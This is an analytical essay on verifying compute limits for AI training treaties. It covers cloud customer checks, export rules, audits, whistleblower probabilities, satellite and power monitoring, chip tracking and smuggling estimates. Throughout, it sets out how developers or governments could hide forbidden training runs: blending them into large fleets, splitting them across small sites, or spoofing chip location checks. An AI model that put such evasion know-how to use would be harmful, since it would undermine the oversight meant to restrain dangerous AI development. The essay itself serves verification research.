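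In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) also want providers to share information. They suggest checking who ultimately owns a customer and whether its line of business fits the computing it buys, so that a biology laboratory with an unusually large bill would prompt questions. Auditors could then compare the provider's allocation logs, billing records and usage figures. Avellar and Grunewald rate the line-of-business comparison as weak and the audit as moderately effective.

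One of their suggestions would let growth help the customer. To keep the checks from covering too many people, they would apply them only above a certain level of use, which regulators could revise periodically or tie to the amount of computing the industry produces each year. If the cut-off were 0.2% of yearly production, it would have been about 27,000 H100-equivalents in 2025, and a customer using 32,000 would have faced the checks. If production grew 2.5-fold in 2026, the cut-off would rise to about 68,000, and the same customer would escape the checks even though the provider still had the records.

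### What the law asks of providers

The United States has been slow to adopt rules on customer checks. The Department of Commerce's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* of January 2024 would have required cloud providers to identify their customers and report the training of large AI models. (KYC, or "know your customer", is the banking term for checks against money laundering.) According to Lawfare, providers would have collected names, payment details and internet addresses, identified the real owners behind foreign accounts, and reported how much computing a training run was expected to use and when it would start and finish. The proposal also covered resellers. In 2026, the draft House bill *To require know your customer rules for United States cloud computing companies* was still proposing such a duty.

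Export controls have since gone further for one group of customers. BIS, the US agency that administers these controls, had held since 2009 that renting out computing power over a network was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A foreign company could therefore rent chips in a third country that it could not legally import. BIS (2026) released a rule in November to prevent this.

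The rule took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips when the supplier knows that a data center will use them to provide "significant" computing to companies based in China, Macau or other places under a US arms embargo. "Significant" means a total processing performance above 12,000,000. This measure multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits it works with, and the cut-off corresponds to about 760 H100s. At 40% utilisation, 760 H100s would need more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ FLOP, so the cut-off is far below what a threshold-size run requires. The cut-off does not rise as the industry grows.

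Two provisions make it harder to stay under the limit by dividing the work. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the limit applies to the combined capacity of data centers that operate as a linked whole, and that a customer's nationality depends on where its ultimate parent company has its headquarters. But the rule concerns who the customer is rather than what it computes, so it would not reveal a forbidden run by an American company, or by a Chinese company whose provider had a licence.

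The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* describes a system in which a developer notifies its government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and the cloud provider confirms the notification before granting access to the chips. Airlines and banks already perform comparable checks on passengers and account holders. A developer could still rent chips in a country outside the system, which the Board mentions as a weakness of checks that depend on where the hardware is.

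All of this works best against a customer with little other reason to rent tens of thousands of chips. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their computing, so a provider would expect them to use enormous amounts. The provider could confirm the total from its bills, but without seeing the code it could not tell whether 2% of that total, the run's share of OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025, went to a forbidden run. The run would be hidden among the customer's own computing, which has grown even faster than the world's capacity.

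### A company and its government

A company that trains a forbidden model on its own chips also writes the records that a regulator will read. The government can demand declarations and send auditors, but it can punish a false declaration only if someone notices that it is false.

If a company rents its chips, the regulator can compare its accounts with the provider's, which would catch a developer that reported fewer chips than it had rented. Google and Meta run their own data centers and train their own models, so for much of their computing, no other company has records to compare. Baker and colleagues suggest using financial audits to check whether a company's cash flows add up and whether its declared activities make sense. For example, a leading AI company that claimed to have used $1 billion of computing on weather simulations would look suspicious. But an audit could miss an extra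 training run if the company already owns its chips, or has rented them for years ahead, because it pays no separate bill for that run.

Keeping people's accounts of a hidden run consistent is harder than keeping the invoices consistent. Baker and colleagues counted the contributors named in papers on prominent models and found 287 for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google DeepMind's Gemini. The companies define a contributor differently, so the differences between these counts aren't very informative. The lists probably leave out many people who would learn of some violations, such as data center technicians and suppliers' staff.

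A secret run would need fewer people than a public product does. According to Baker and colleagues, those who would know about an undeclared run in a known cluster include:

- the researchers and engineers who work on it, or on a lawful project altered to cover for it;
- the executives and officials who order or coordinate it;
- the specialists who defeat the monitoring equipment, if there is any;
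- the staff who manage or oversee the cluster.

None of these groups has to grow when the company buys more chips elsewhere. If n people know about the run and each independently reports it with probability p, the chance that at least one does is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The table applies this to an imagined team of 20, to the 85 people OpenAI named as core contributors to GPT-4, and to the full contributor lists for GPT-4 and Gemini.

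| People who know | Each reports with probability 0.1% | Each reports with probability 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2% | 18% |
| 85 | 8% | 57% |
| 287 | 25% | 94% |
| 1,254 | 71% | more than 99% |

But real employees are not independent, and a company that intends to break the law will choose people it trusts. Baker and colleagues accept that a small, well-vetted and closely watched group might keep the secret, and they say it is unclear how reliable whistleblower programmes and interviews are.

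Fleet growth reduces the number of people who might find out about a hidden run by accident. In 2023, the run would have taken 31% of OpenAI's chips, and researchers whose own projects had stalled would surely have asked why. By 2025, it would have taken only 2%. The people working on it would still know, but their colleagues may not notice anything missing.

A verifier can raise p, the chance that someone who knows will speak, by offering rewards. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties their information leads to. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) cites Merrill Lynch, a bank that had misused up to $58 billion a day of its customers' money. Three whistleblowers revealed the misuse, the bank settled for $415 million in 2016, and the three received $83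 million. Rewards also invite false accusations, so Baker and colleagues would pay only when someone else can confirm the report.

They would also give employees a safe opportunity to talk. The company would regularly send relevant staff to an office that the verifier controls, and every visit would last the same amount of time, so that nobody could tell from its length who had reported something. During the visit, an employee could read the company's declarations about their own work and say whether they were true. Even an employee who doesn't know of a violation may know that a project used half as many chips as declared. If the company sent actors in place of the real engineers, the actors could report that too.

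Interviews can help detect a hidden run even when nobody wants to confess, because several people have to tell the same false story. Baker and colleagues propose limiting the questions to an agreed scope to protect trade secrets.

Automation threatens this source of evidence more than fleet growth does. If AI systems do most of the engineering, n could fall from hundreds to a few dozen. Managers and data center technicians would probably remain. Baker and colleagues also mention a possible requirement that these AI systems be trained to refuse to help with violations and to report them. A company could remove this training, but the people who removed it would then also know about the violation.

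### A government and its rivals

A government can order a company to run the training, write its declarations and keep its staff quiet. Employees under surveillance may have no safe way to contact a foreign verifier, and promises of money or asylum may not overcome a serious state effort to enforce loyalty. If the treaty gives inspectors no access, other governments have to rely on what they can learn from outside.

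Wasil and colleagues use an arms-control term, "national technical means", for these methods, which include satellite images, heat readings and data on electricity use. They add informants to the list. Economists have used electricity data in a similar way, comparing China's consumption with its reported growth to argue that the growth figures were too high. Wasil and colleagues expect coarse power readings from data centers to reveal only large violations.

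At the end of 2025, OpenAI's data centers had 1.9 gigawatts of electrical capacity for about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, or 1.1 kilowatts each. At that rate, the 32,000 H100-equivalents needed for a 90-day run of 10²⁶ FLOP draw about 35 megawatts, as much as 27,000 American households. (Older H100s would draw about 46 megawatts.) A new 35-megawatt site needs a substation, cooling equipment and backup generators, and analysts watching the area would have a good chance of noticing it. On a one-gigawatt campus, the same run takes 3.5% of the power, and if it replaces other work there, the campus's total power use doesn't change.

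Growth therefore gives a government large existing sites where it can carry out the run without building anything. The run would have needed 40% of the chips at the world's largest AI data center in August 2024, but less than 3% by November 2026.

### The suspect's own fleet

A verifier who suspects a particular government of hiding a training run has to compare the run with the chips that government can use. For example, the chips at Colossus 2 in Tennessee do not help hide a run in Inner Mongolia. Countries differ greatly in how many chips they have.

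*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates the power of each building at one of China's largest AI sites from the type, size and number of cooling units on satellite images. Some buildings had so few cooling units that they probably held no powerful AI chips. Four had dense cooling, enough for 286 megawatts of computing equipment. Water vapour above a cooling tower and the coloured blur of moving fans suggested that buildings were in use. Only one of the four showed no sign of operation.

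Cottier and Bye concluded from Huawei's chip sales that the operating buildings at Horinger held about 105,000 of the company's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of its older 910B chips. Together these equal about 81,000 H100s. Colossus 2 had about 14 times as much capacity by the same measure, and they expect Horinger to remain far behind until at least 2028.

A 90-day run of 10²⁶ FLOP would occupy about 40% of Horinger but less than 3% of Colossus 2. It would also need more chips and power in China. One 910C does about 76% of the work of an H100, so the run would need about 42,000 of them. If Horinger's four buildings have similar power capacity, the three in use have about 215 megawatts, or 2.7 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. The run would then draw about 85 megawatts, more than twice as much as on OpenAI's mix of chips.

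The contrast is similar for whole countries. Estimates from customs records suggest that about 10% of the 16 million H100-equivalents in operation at the end of 2025 were in China and 72% in the United States. If so, the run would take 2% of Chinese capacity and 0.3% of American capacity. The United States will probably keep its lead for some time, since Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much total computing capacity as Nvidia. The four-premise argument thus applies unevenly to the two most likely parties to a treaty, because an American run would have much more lawful computing around it.

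But a small background helps only an observer who can measure it well. The 90% interval for Horinger's capacity runs from 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents, so the hidden run's 32,000 chips could be anywhere from 23% to 89% of the site. Because the width of that interval is more than three times the size of the run, someone who knows the site's capacity only from satellite images cannot tell whether those chips are missing from the declared work. Outside observation of existing sites was already too imprecise, so further growth hides little that it could have found.

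Insiders are better placed to detect a hidden run. Taking 40% of one of the country's largest AI sites for three months would displace much other work, and many customers and engineers would notice. Foreign intelligence services could learn of the run from these people or their communications. Baker and colleagues point out that the International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of nuclear violations from national intelligence services rather than through its own work. Governments with weak services could rely on stronger ones. In an agreement between the United States and China, for example, a third country could expect each of the two to watch the other closely. But intelligence is difficult for outsiders to check, and an accused government can always deny it.

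China also uses computing in other countries' data centers. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, put China's remote access to foreign clouds at the equivalent of about 1 million H100s in 2026 and forecast 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The forecast appeared three weeks before the new American rule, which may lower the 2027 figure. A Chinese developer using these chips is again a customer, and a foreign company holds the booking records and bills. A government that wanted to hide a forbidden run would therefore have good reason to keep it at home, where its capacity is smaller.

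### Few owners with large fleets

Five hyperscalers own 71% of the world's AI computing capacity, so a verifier has fewer companies to deal with but more computing to account for at each. The UN Scientific Advisory Board considers this concentration an advantage because a system of checks needs only a few parties to agree.

Suppose five companies owned all 16 million chips in equal shares, and a verifier could account for 99% of each company's computing. The remaining 1% would be 32,000 chips per company, just enough for the run. If 500 companies each owned 32,000 chips, the same precision would leave only 320 chips unaccounted for at each, and the run would need all of one company's chips. But the verifier would have to conduct 500 audits instead of five, and persuade 500 companies to allow them.

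A verifier with access to the buildings can have most of both advantages. An agreement with one hyperscaler can cover dozens of data centers, with a separate account of the work done at each. The verifier still has to check that the company has listed every site and that work reported as moving between sites did move. A regulator can order a company to provide these accounts, but a foreign government needs a treaty to get them. Without one, it can observe only what is visible from outside, such as the cooling towers.

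When fewer companies own the world's computing capacity, losing one company's cooperation also leaves more of that capacity hidden. If 500 companies owned equal shares, one that falsified its records would hide 0.2% of the world's capacity from the verifier. If five companies did, it would hide 20%, enough for 100 simultaneous runs that each used 0.2%.

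## Chips outside the monitored fleet

Cloud records, audits and random samples of declared chips can reveal a hidden run only if the verifier knows that the chips exist. The risk of a hidden run on unregistered chips depends on how many chips escape tracking and whether that number grows with the industry. One of the most detailed estimates of that number comes from a plan for a treaty between the United States and China.

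### Tracing chips under Plan A

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, is a scenario built around a recommendation called Plan A. Under this plan, the two governments would delay superintelligence (AI smarter than people in every way) until about 2040. Because neither trusts the other, each would have to know where nearly all of the other's AI chips are.

New chips are easier to control than existing ones. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text, explains that only a few companies design AI chips and only a few factories can make them. Both governments would order these companies to sell only to licensed customers, and auditors from both sides would check that they did. In Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, Alexander compares the rules to those for addictive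 medicines. Factories and buyers would have to register and accept inspections, and a buyer would need permission to resell.

Most of the chips already sold are in data centers too large to hide. Investigators would trace the rest through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and its manufacturer TSMC. The chips would then move to licensed data centers that the other side could inspect. According to Astral Codex Ten, the AI Futures Project estimates that the two governments could find 98.5% of existing chips this way.

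The plan's supplement on covert projects gives the reasoning. It assumes a competent Chinese effort to divert chips, starting a year before the deal, and competent American enforcement. The supplement estimates that China could acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% (an 80% interval) of the world's AI computing capacity without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The missing 1.5% in Alexander's summary is close to the pessimistic end of this range.

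The median estimate is about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, without accounting for the chance that the United States discovers the project. That is almost a tenth of the capacity in operation at the end of 2025, but in the scenario, the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents by the start of 2029.

Alexander also describes the hidden 1.5% as a share of China's own chips, which would be far fewer chips. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China has access to about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, including smuggled chips and foreign chips it uses remotely. Hiding 1.5% of those would leave 42,000 outside the monitored fleet. The supplement's upper figure, 1.4% of the 20 million sold worldwide, is 280,000, or a tenth of the 2.8 million.

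### Thirty runs a year or two

A run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs about 8,000 H100-equivalents for a year at 40% utilisation. If 1.5% of the 16 million in operation at the end of 2025 escaped tracking, the 240,000 hidden chips could complete about thirty such runs a year. If 0.1% escaped, the 16,000 hidden chips could complete about two.

A verifier that found 99.9% of the world's chips still could not enforce a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, because the 16,000 chips left hidden could do two training runs of that size a year. To rule out even one run a year, the verifier would have to find more than 99.95% of the chips. At the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, the 16,000 hidden chips could do 200 runs a year.

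### A leak from production and a stock missed once

Whether these numbers grow with the industry depends on how the chips end up outside monitoring. If smugglers divert a constant share of production, the hidden stock grows in proportion to the world's stock. If investigators miss some existing chips when the treaty begins but control all later production, the number of hidden chips stays constant or declines as chips fail, and their share of the world's capacity falls.

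A real treaty could have both problems, so the hidden stock changes from one year to the next according to

hidden chips next year = hidden chips now × (1 − f) + ℓ × new chips

where f is the fraction of hidden chips that fail during the year and ℓ is the share of new production that leaks. The table starts from 16 million H100-equivalents and follows the hidden stock while the world's fleet triples twice, to 48 million and then 144 million. At the growth rate of 2025, that takes about two years. Each cell gives the number of hidden chips, their share of the fleet and the runs of 10²⁶ FLOP they could do in a year.

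| How chips escape | At the start | After one tripling | After two triplings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5% of all production leaks | 240,000 (1.5%), 30 runs | 720,000 (1.5%), 90 runs | 2.16 million (1.5%), 270 runs |
| 0.1% of all production leaks | 16,000 (0.1%), 2 runs | 48,000 (0.1%), 6 runs | 144,000 (0.1%), 18 runs |
| 240,000 missed once, none fail | 240,000 (1.5%), 30 runs | 240,000 (0.5%), 30 runs | 240,000 (0.17%), 30 runs |
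| 240,000 missed once, a fifth fail each year | 240,000 (1.5%), 30 runs | 192,000 (0.4%), 24 runs | 154,000 (0.1%), 19 runs |
| 240,000 missed once, then 0.1% of new chips leak | 240,000 (1.5%), 30 runs | 272,000 (0.6%), 34 runs | 368,000 (0.3%), 46 runs |

In a fast-growing industry, losing track of a small fraction of new chips soon matters as much as missing many chips in the original search. If one in every thousand new chips escapes monitoring, the number of hidden chips grows by half in two years, even though their share of the fleet falls to a fifth of its initial value. A verifier who tracked only the share would therefore think the problem was shrinking.

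The failure rate in the fourth row is a guess. It roughly fits the view of one participant in the AI Futures Project's online discussion of the plan, who believed that most chips break after about five years of use. Another participant expected untracked computing to decline also because owners might sell hidden chips to a government buy-back programme, new managers might change their minds or reveal the chips, and intelligence agencies would have more time to look. But an operator could keep spare chips switched off so that they wear out more slowly.

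Plan A would put auditors in chip factories to try to stop new chips from being diverted, so that the only hidden chips would be those missed before the treaty started. Until then, diversion can continue. If diverters can take 1.5% of all chips sold, and the world's fleet triples once more before the two governments sign, the treaty would begin with 720,000 hidden chips instead of 240,000. Growth before an agreement may therefore worsen the problem of unmonitored chips more than growth after it.

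### Smuggled and untraced chips today

The evidence to date looks more like the diversion of part of chip production. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents (90% interval 290,000 to 1.6 million) into China by the end of 2025, in violation of American export controls. That is about 3% of the world's total, and enough for some 80 runs of 10²⁶ FLOP a year.

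Epoch AI estimated the number of smuggled chips in two ways. The first started with indictments and press reports, which contained allegations covering nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents diverted or missing outside China. Epoch AI discounted this total for errors, then scaled it up for undetected cases. The scaling affects the result most, because the share of smuggling that comes to light could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 80%. The second method multiplied the number of sellers on China's grey market by the volume each handles. The first method gave a median of about 530,000 H100-equivalents and the second about 700,000. The combined estimate gives more weight to the first.

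By the same estimate, the flow of smuggled chips rose from 159,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 to 480,000 in 2025. The industry's total additions grew almost as fast, so the smuggled share rose only from about 3% to 3.5%, though two years of rough data are not enough to establish a constant rate. Epoch AI attributes part of the increase to tighter controls, which gave buyers more reason to smuggle, and thinks the flow may have fallen since several large operations were recently disrupted.

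Two cases account for almost 90% of the alleged total. In one, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting servers worth $2.5 billion through a company that could not have used or stored most of them. The other concerns Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors. When Nvidia counted the company's equipment, it found the equivalent of about 86,000, but nobody has established that the other 50,000 went to China.

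Sales records may not show where a chip is, because the recorded buyer may be a front company. Small shipments are also hard to follow. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips diverted through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025. Together they were worth about $13.4 million, the price of a few hundred H100s.

A treaty verifier might still find smuggled chips. Selling them is legal inside China, so many are probably used there for ordinary commercial work, and Chinese officials may be able to find them. Those officials might not declare the chips to American inspectors, though. The smuggling estimate also leaves out chips hidden in other countries, including the United States.

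Public records leave a much larger share of chips untraced. In the count that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, 22% of frontier chips had no known owner. Governments with access to company records and the power to inspect would do far better, but to find 98.5% of the chips they would have to cut the untraced share about fifteenfold, from 22% to 1.5%. The hardest chips to find would be those someone had tried to hide.

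### Following chips or looking for buildings

Investigators could instead look for the data centers. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?* argues that satellites can find today's large sites and that this alone might locate most high-end AI chips. But it warns that governments may try to conceal future sites, such as by building them inside a mountain. The 240,000 chips in the example would draw about 350 megawatts if they were H100s, which would be conspicuous at one site. If they were divided evenly among 240 buildings, each building would draw about 1.5 megawatts.

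Scher and Thiergart prefer to track chips and their supply chain. They expect covert data centers to be difficult to detect, and advances in distributed training will let developers split a large run across many sites, so a search for large buildings could miss it. Chips are also closer to what the rules are meant to control, since a data center may do work unrelated to AI.

One proposed method is for each chip to report its own location. A trusted server sends the chip a message, and the chip signs its answer with a secret key. Since no signal travels faster than light, the reply time sets a maximum distance between the chip and the server. Inspectors don't need access to the building, and the owner reveals only a general location. But someone who extracts the key can make the chip appear to be elsewhere.

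American lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in 2025 to help enforce export controls. The bill would require location tracking for advanced chips, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. In January 2026, according to Astral Codex Ten, the Trump administration told AI chipmakers to check their customers' identities and to prove that those customers check theirs. Such rules help investigators find chips sold in the future more than chips already missing.

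Under the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, large data centers could stay where they are, in private hands, supervised by their own government and an international body. Owners of smaller groups of chips might have to move them into a larger, monitored data center and use them remotely. The drafters don't consider this a heavy burden, since customers of cloud companies already work this way. Any sizeable group of AI chips outside an approved site would then be suspicious whatever it was computing, which would simplify the search for hidden training runs but would not help with chips that nobody could find.

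### How long tracking can work

Tracking works only if a dangerous training run needs specialized chips. Ordinary computers and phones are poor substitutes because they have little memory and the connections between them are slow. When Alexander wrote, the largest successful training run spread over separate locations had reached only about 0.1% of frontier scale, and it used AI chips. Even a government could not secretly borrow enough consumer devices to train one frontier model, which Plan A estimates would take 5% to 10% of all the phones and computers in the world.

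That protection weakens as the world makes more devices. If consumer hardware were on course to roughly double from its present level, Plan A would have governments limit production with tradable permits or require designs that cannot train AI. Astral Codex Ten puts that point in the mid-2030s at current growth rates, and earlier if AI speeds up the economy.

Better algorithms are a more immediate problem because they reduce the computing power needed to train a dangerous model. Alexander writes that once a university's computers are enough, neither government can be sure that the other isn't training one. He expects this within a few decades and concludes that the two governments should achieve what they want from the deal within a decade or two.

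If algorithms keep improving at the recent pace of sixfold a year, a run that needs 8,000 H100s for a year would need only 37 after three years. Plan A would slow this progress through regulation, but a participant in the AI Futures Project's discussion doubted that governments could slow it by more than half. At half the pace, the same fall would take six years. Superintelligence may need far more than 10²⁶ FLOP to begin with, which would leave more time, but nobody knows how much more.

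Even a single undetected stock of chips can become more dangerous while its share of the world's computing power falls, because training methods improve. The 240,000 hidden chips that can do 30 training runs of a given capability in the first year could do 180 such runs one year later if their operator had the newest methods.

### The dispute of December 2026

On 5 December 2026, the day after Anthropic disclosed that it had trained most of that year's Claude models with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, forum users asked whether Plan A's estimates still held. backslashN pointed out that the plan calls for publishing advances in algorithms on the assumption that inspectors are monitoring every cluster large enough to use them. If frontier models need less computing than outsiders thought, unmonitored chips will soon become dangerous and may already be so. Another user, 2001zhaozhao, concluded that covert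 projects are easier than the plan assumed and that a pause in AI development could not last as long.

2001zhaozhao gave two reasons: a frontier model takes less computing power than people had believed, and better algorithms seem easier to find. Plan A would make the second problem worse by requiring companies to share what they find, so a covert project would get the improvements without having to discover them itself.

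Vladimir Nesov replied to backslashN that the risk from unmonitored chips depends on how much computing the more dangerous capabilities require. He assumed that training Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If methods developed since then make training about three times as efficient, matching Fable 5.0 would still take about 10²⁶ FLOP, and matching its successor, Fable 5.2, would take more.

Nesov's reply is a better defence of the 10²⁶ threshold than of Plan A's assumption about covert projects. An operator with 16,000 hidden chips, the low end of the estimate applied to the 2025 fleet, could do Nesov's run in six months. The same chips would take seven and a half years to train the larger model that Nesov expects next from Anthropic, at 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, but 240,000 chips would take six months. The reply is reassuring about the newest models only if the hidden stock is near the low end of the estimate.

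The main concern in Plan A, though, is a covert project that overtakes everyone else. That would require more than one training run, because the project's researchers would also need computing for experiments. In one branch of the scenario, a Chinese project hides about 500,000 H100-equivalents while the rest of the world has 200 million, half of them used for AI research. One reader of that branch calculated that the project would not reach superintelligence until around 2044, and asked why it needed more than ten years for work that the leading companies had been about a year from finishing.

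The AI Futures Project answered that computing is a key driver of progress and that the hidden project has very little of it. This is also why the plan lets lawful computing grow but restrains research on algorithms, since a covert project can learn about new algorithms but obtain few chips. Anthropic's disclosure weakens this answer because the company attributes most recent gains to algorithms. The disclosure doesn't refute the answer, though, since researchers may need large amounts of computing to discover those algorithms.

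### Would a government take the risk?

A government would also have to believe it could get away with a covert project. MIRI, the institute behind the draft treaty, answers the objection that countries would cheat by relying on many kinds of evidence at once, including supplier audits, satellite images, power use, inspections and whistleblowers. A project that evades one may still be detected through another.

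One participant in the AI Futures Project's discussion went further and argued that neither government would attempt a covert project. In the participant's view, both would have signed the treaty out of real fear of AI, spies would have a better than 70% chance of discovering a covert project, and the other side would then very likely bomb it. The participant was imagining a stricter treaty than Plan A, with the powers having already shown they were serious by destroying their most advanced chipmaking machines.

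If p is the chance of discovery, G what a government would gain from a successful project and L what it would lose if discovered, the attempt pays when

(1 − p) × G > p × L

At a 70% chance of detection, a violation is worthwhile only if the gain from going undetected is more than 2.3 times the loss from being caught. That would deter most violations of most treaties. But another participant objected that each country can always gain power by building an AI somewhat stronger than the treaty allows. If governments thought AI more dangerous, they would agree on a lower limit and still be tempted to exceed it. The first participant replied that countries sometimes keep their word even when they would gain by cheating.

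The threat of retaliation also requires the other side to notice. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) argues that reliably observing a rival's progress is harder than Mutual Assured AI Malfunction assumes. Under that proposal, states would deter one another by threatening to sabotage dangerous AI projects. Nuclear history gives another reason to doubt such threats. A critic of Plan A recalled that some Americans seriously advocated a preventive war against the Soviet nuclear programme, but the United States never launched one. The critic expected steady, deniable cheating below the level at which anyone would retaliate. A small leak from chip production would be easy to deny, and it would supply more chips every year as the industry grew.
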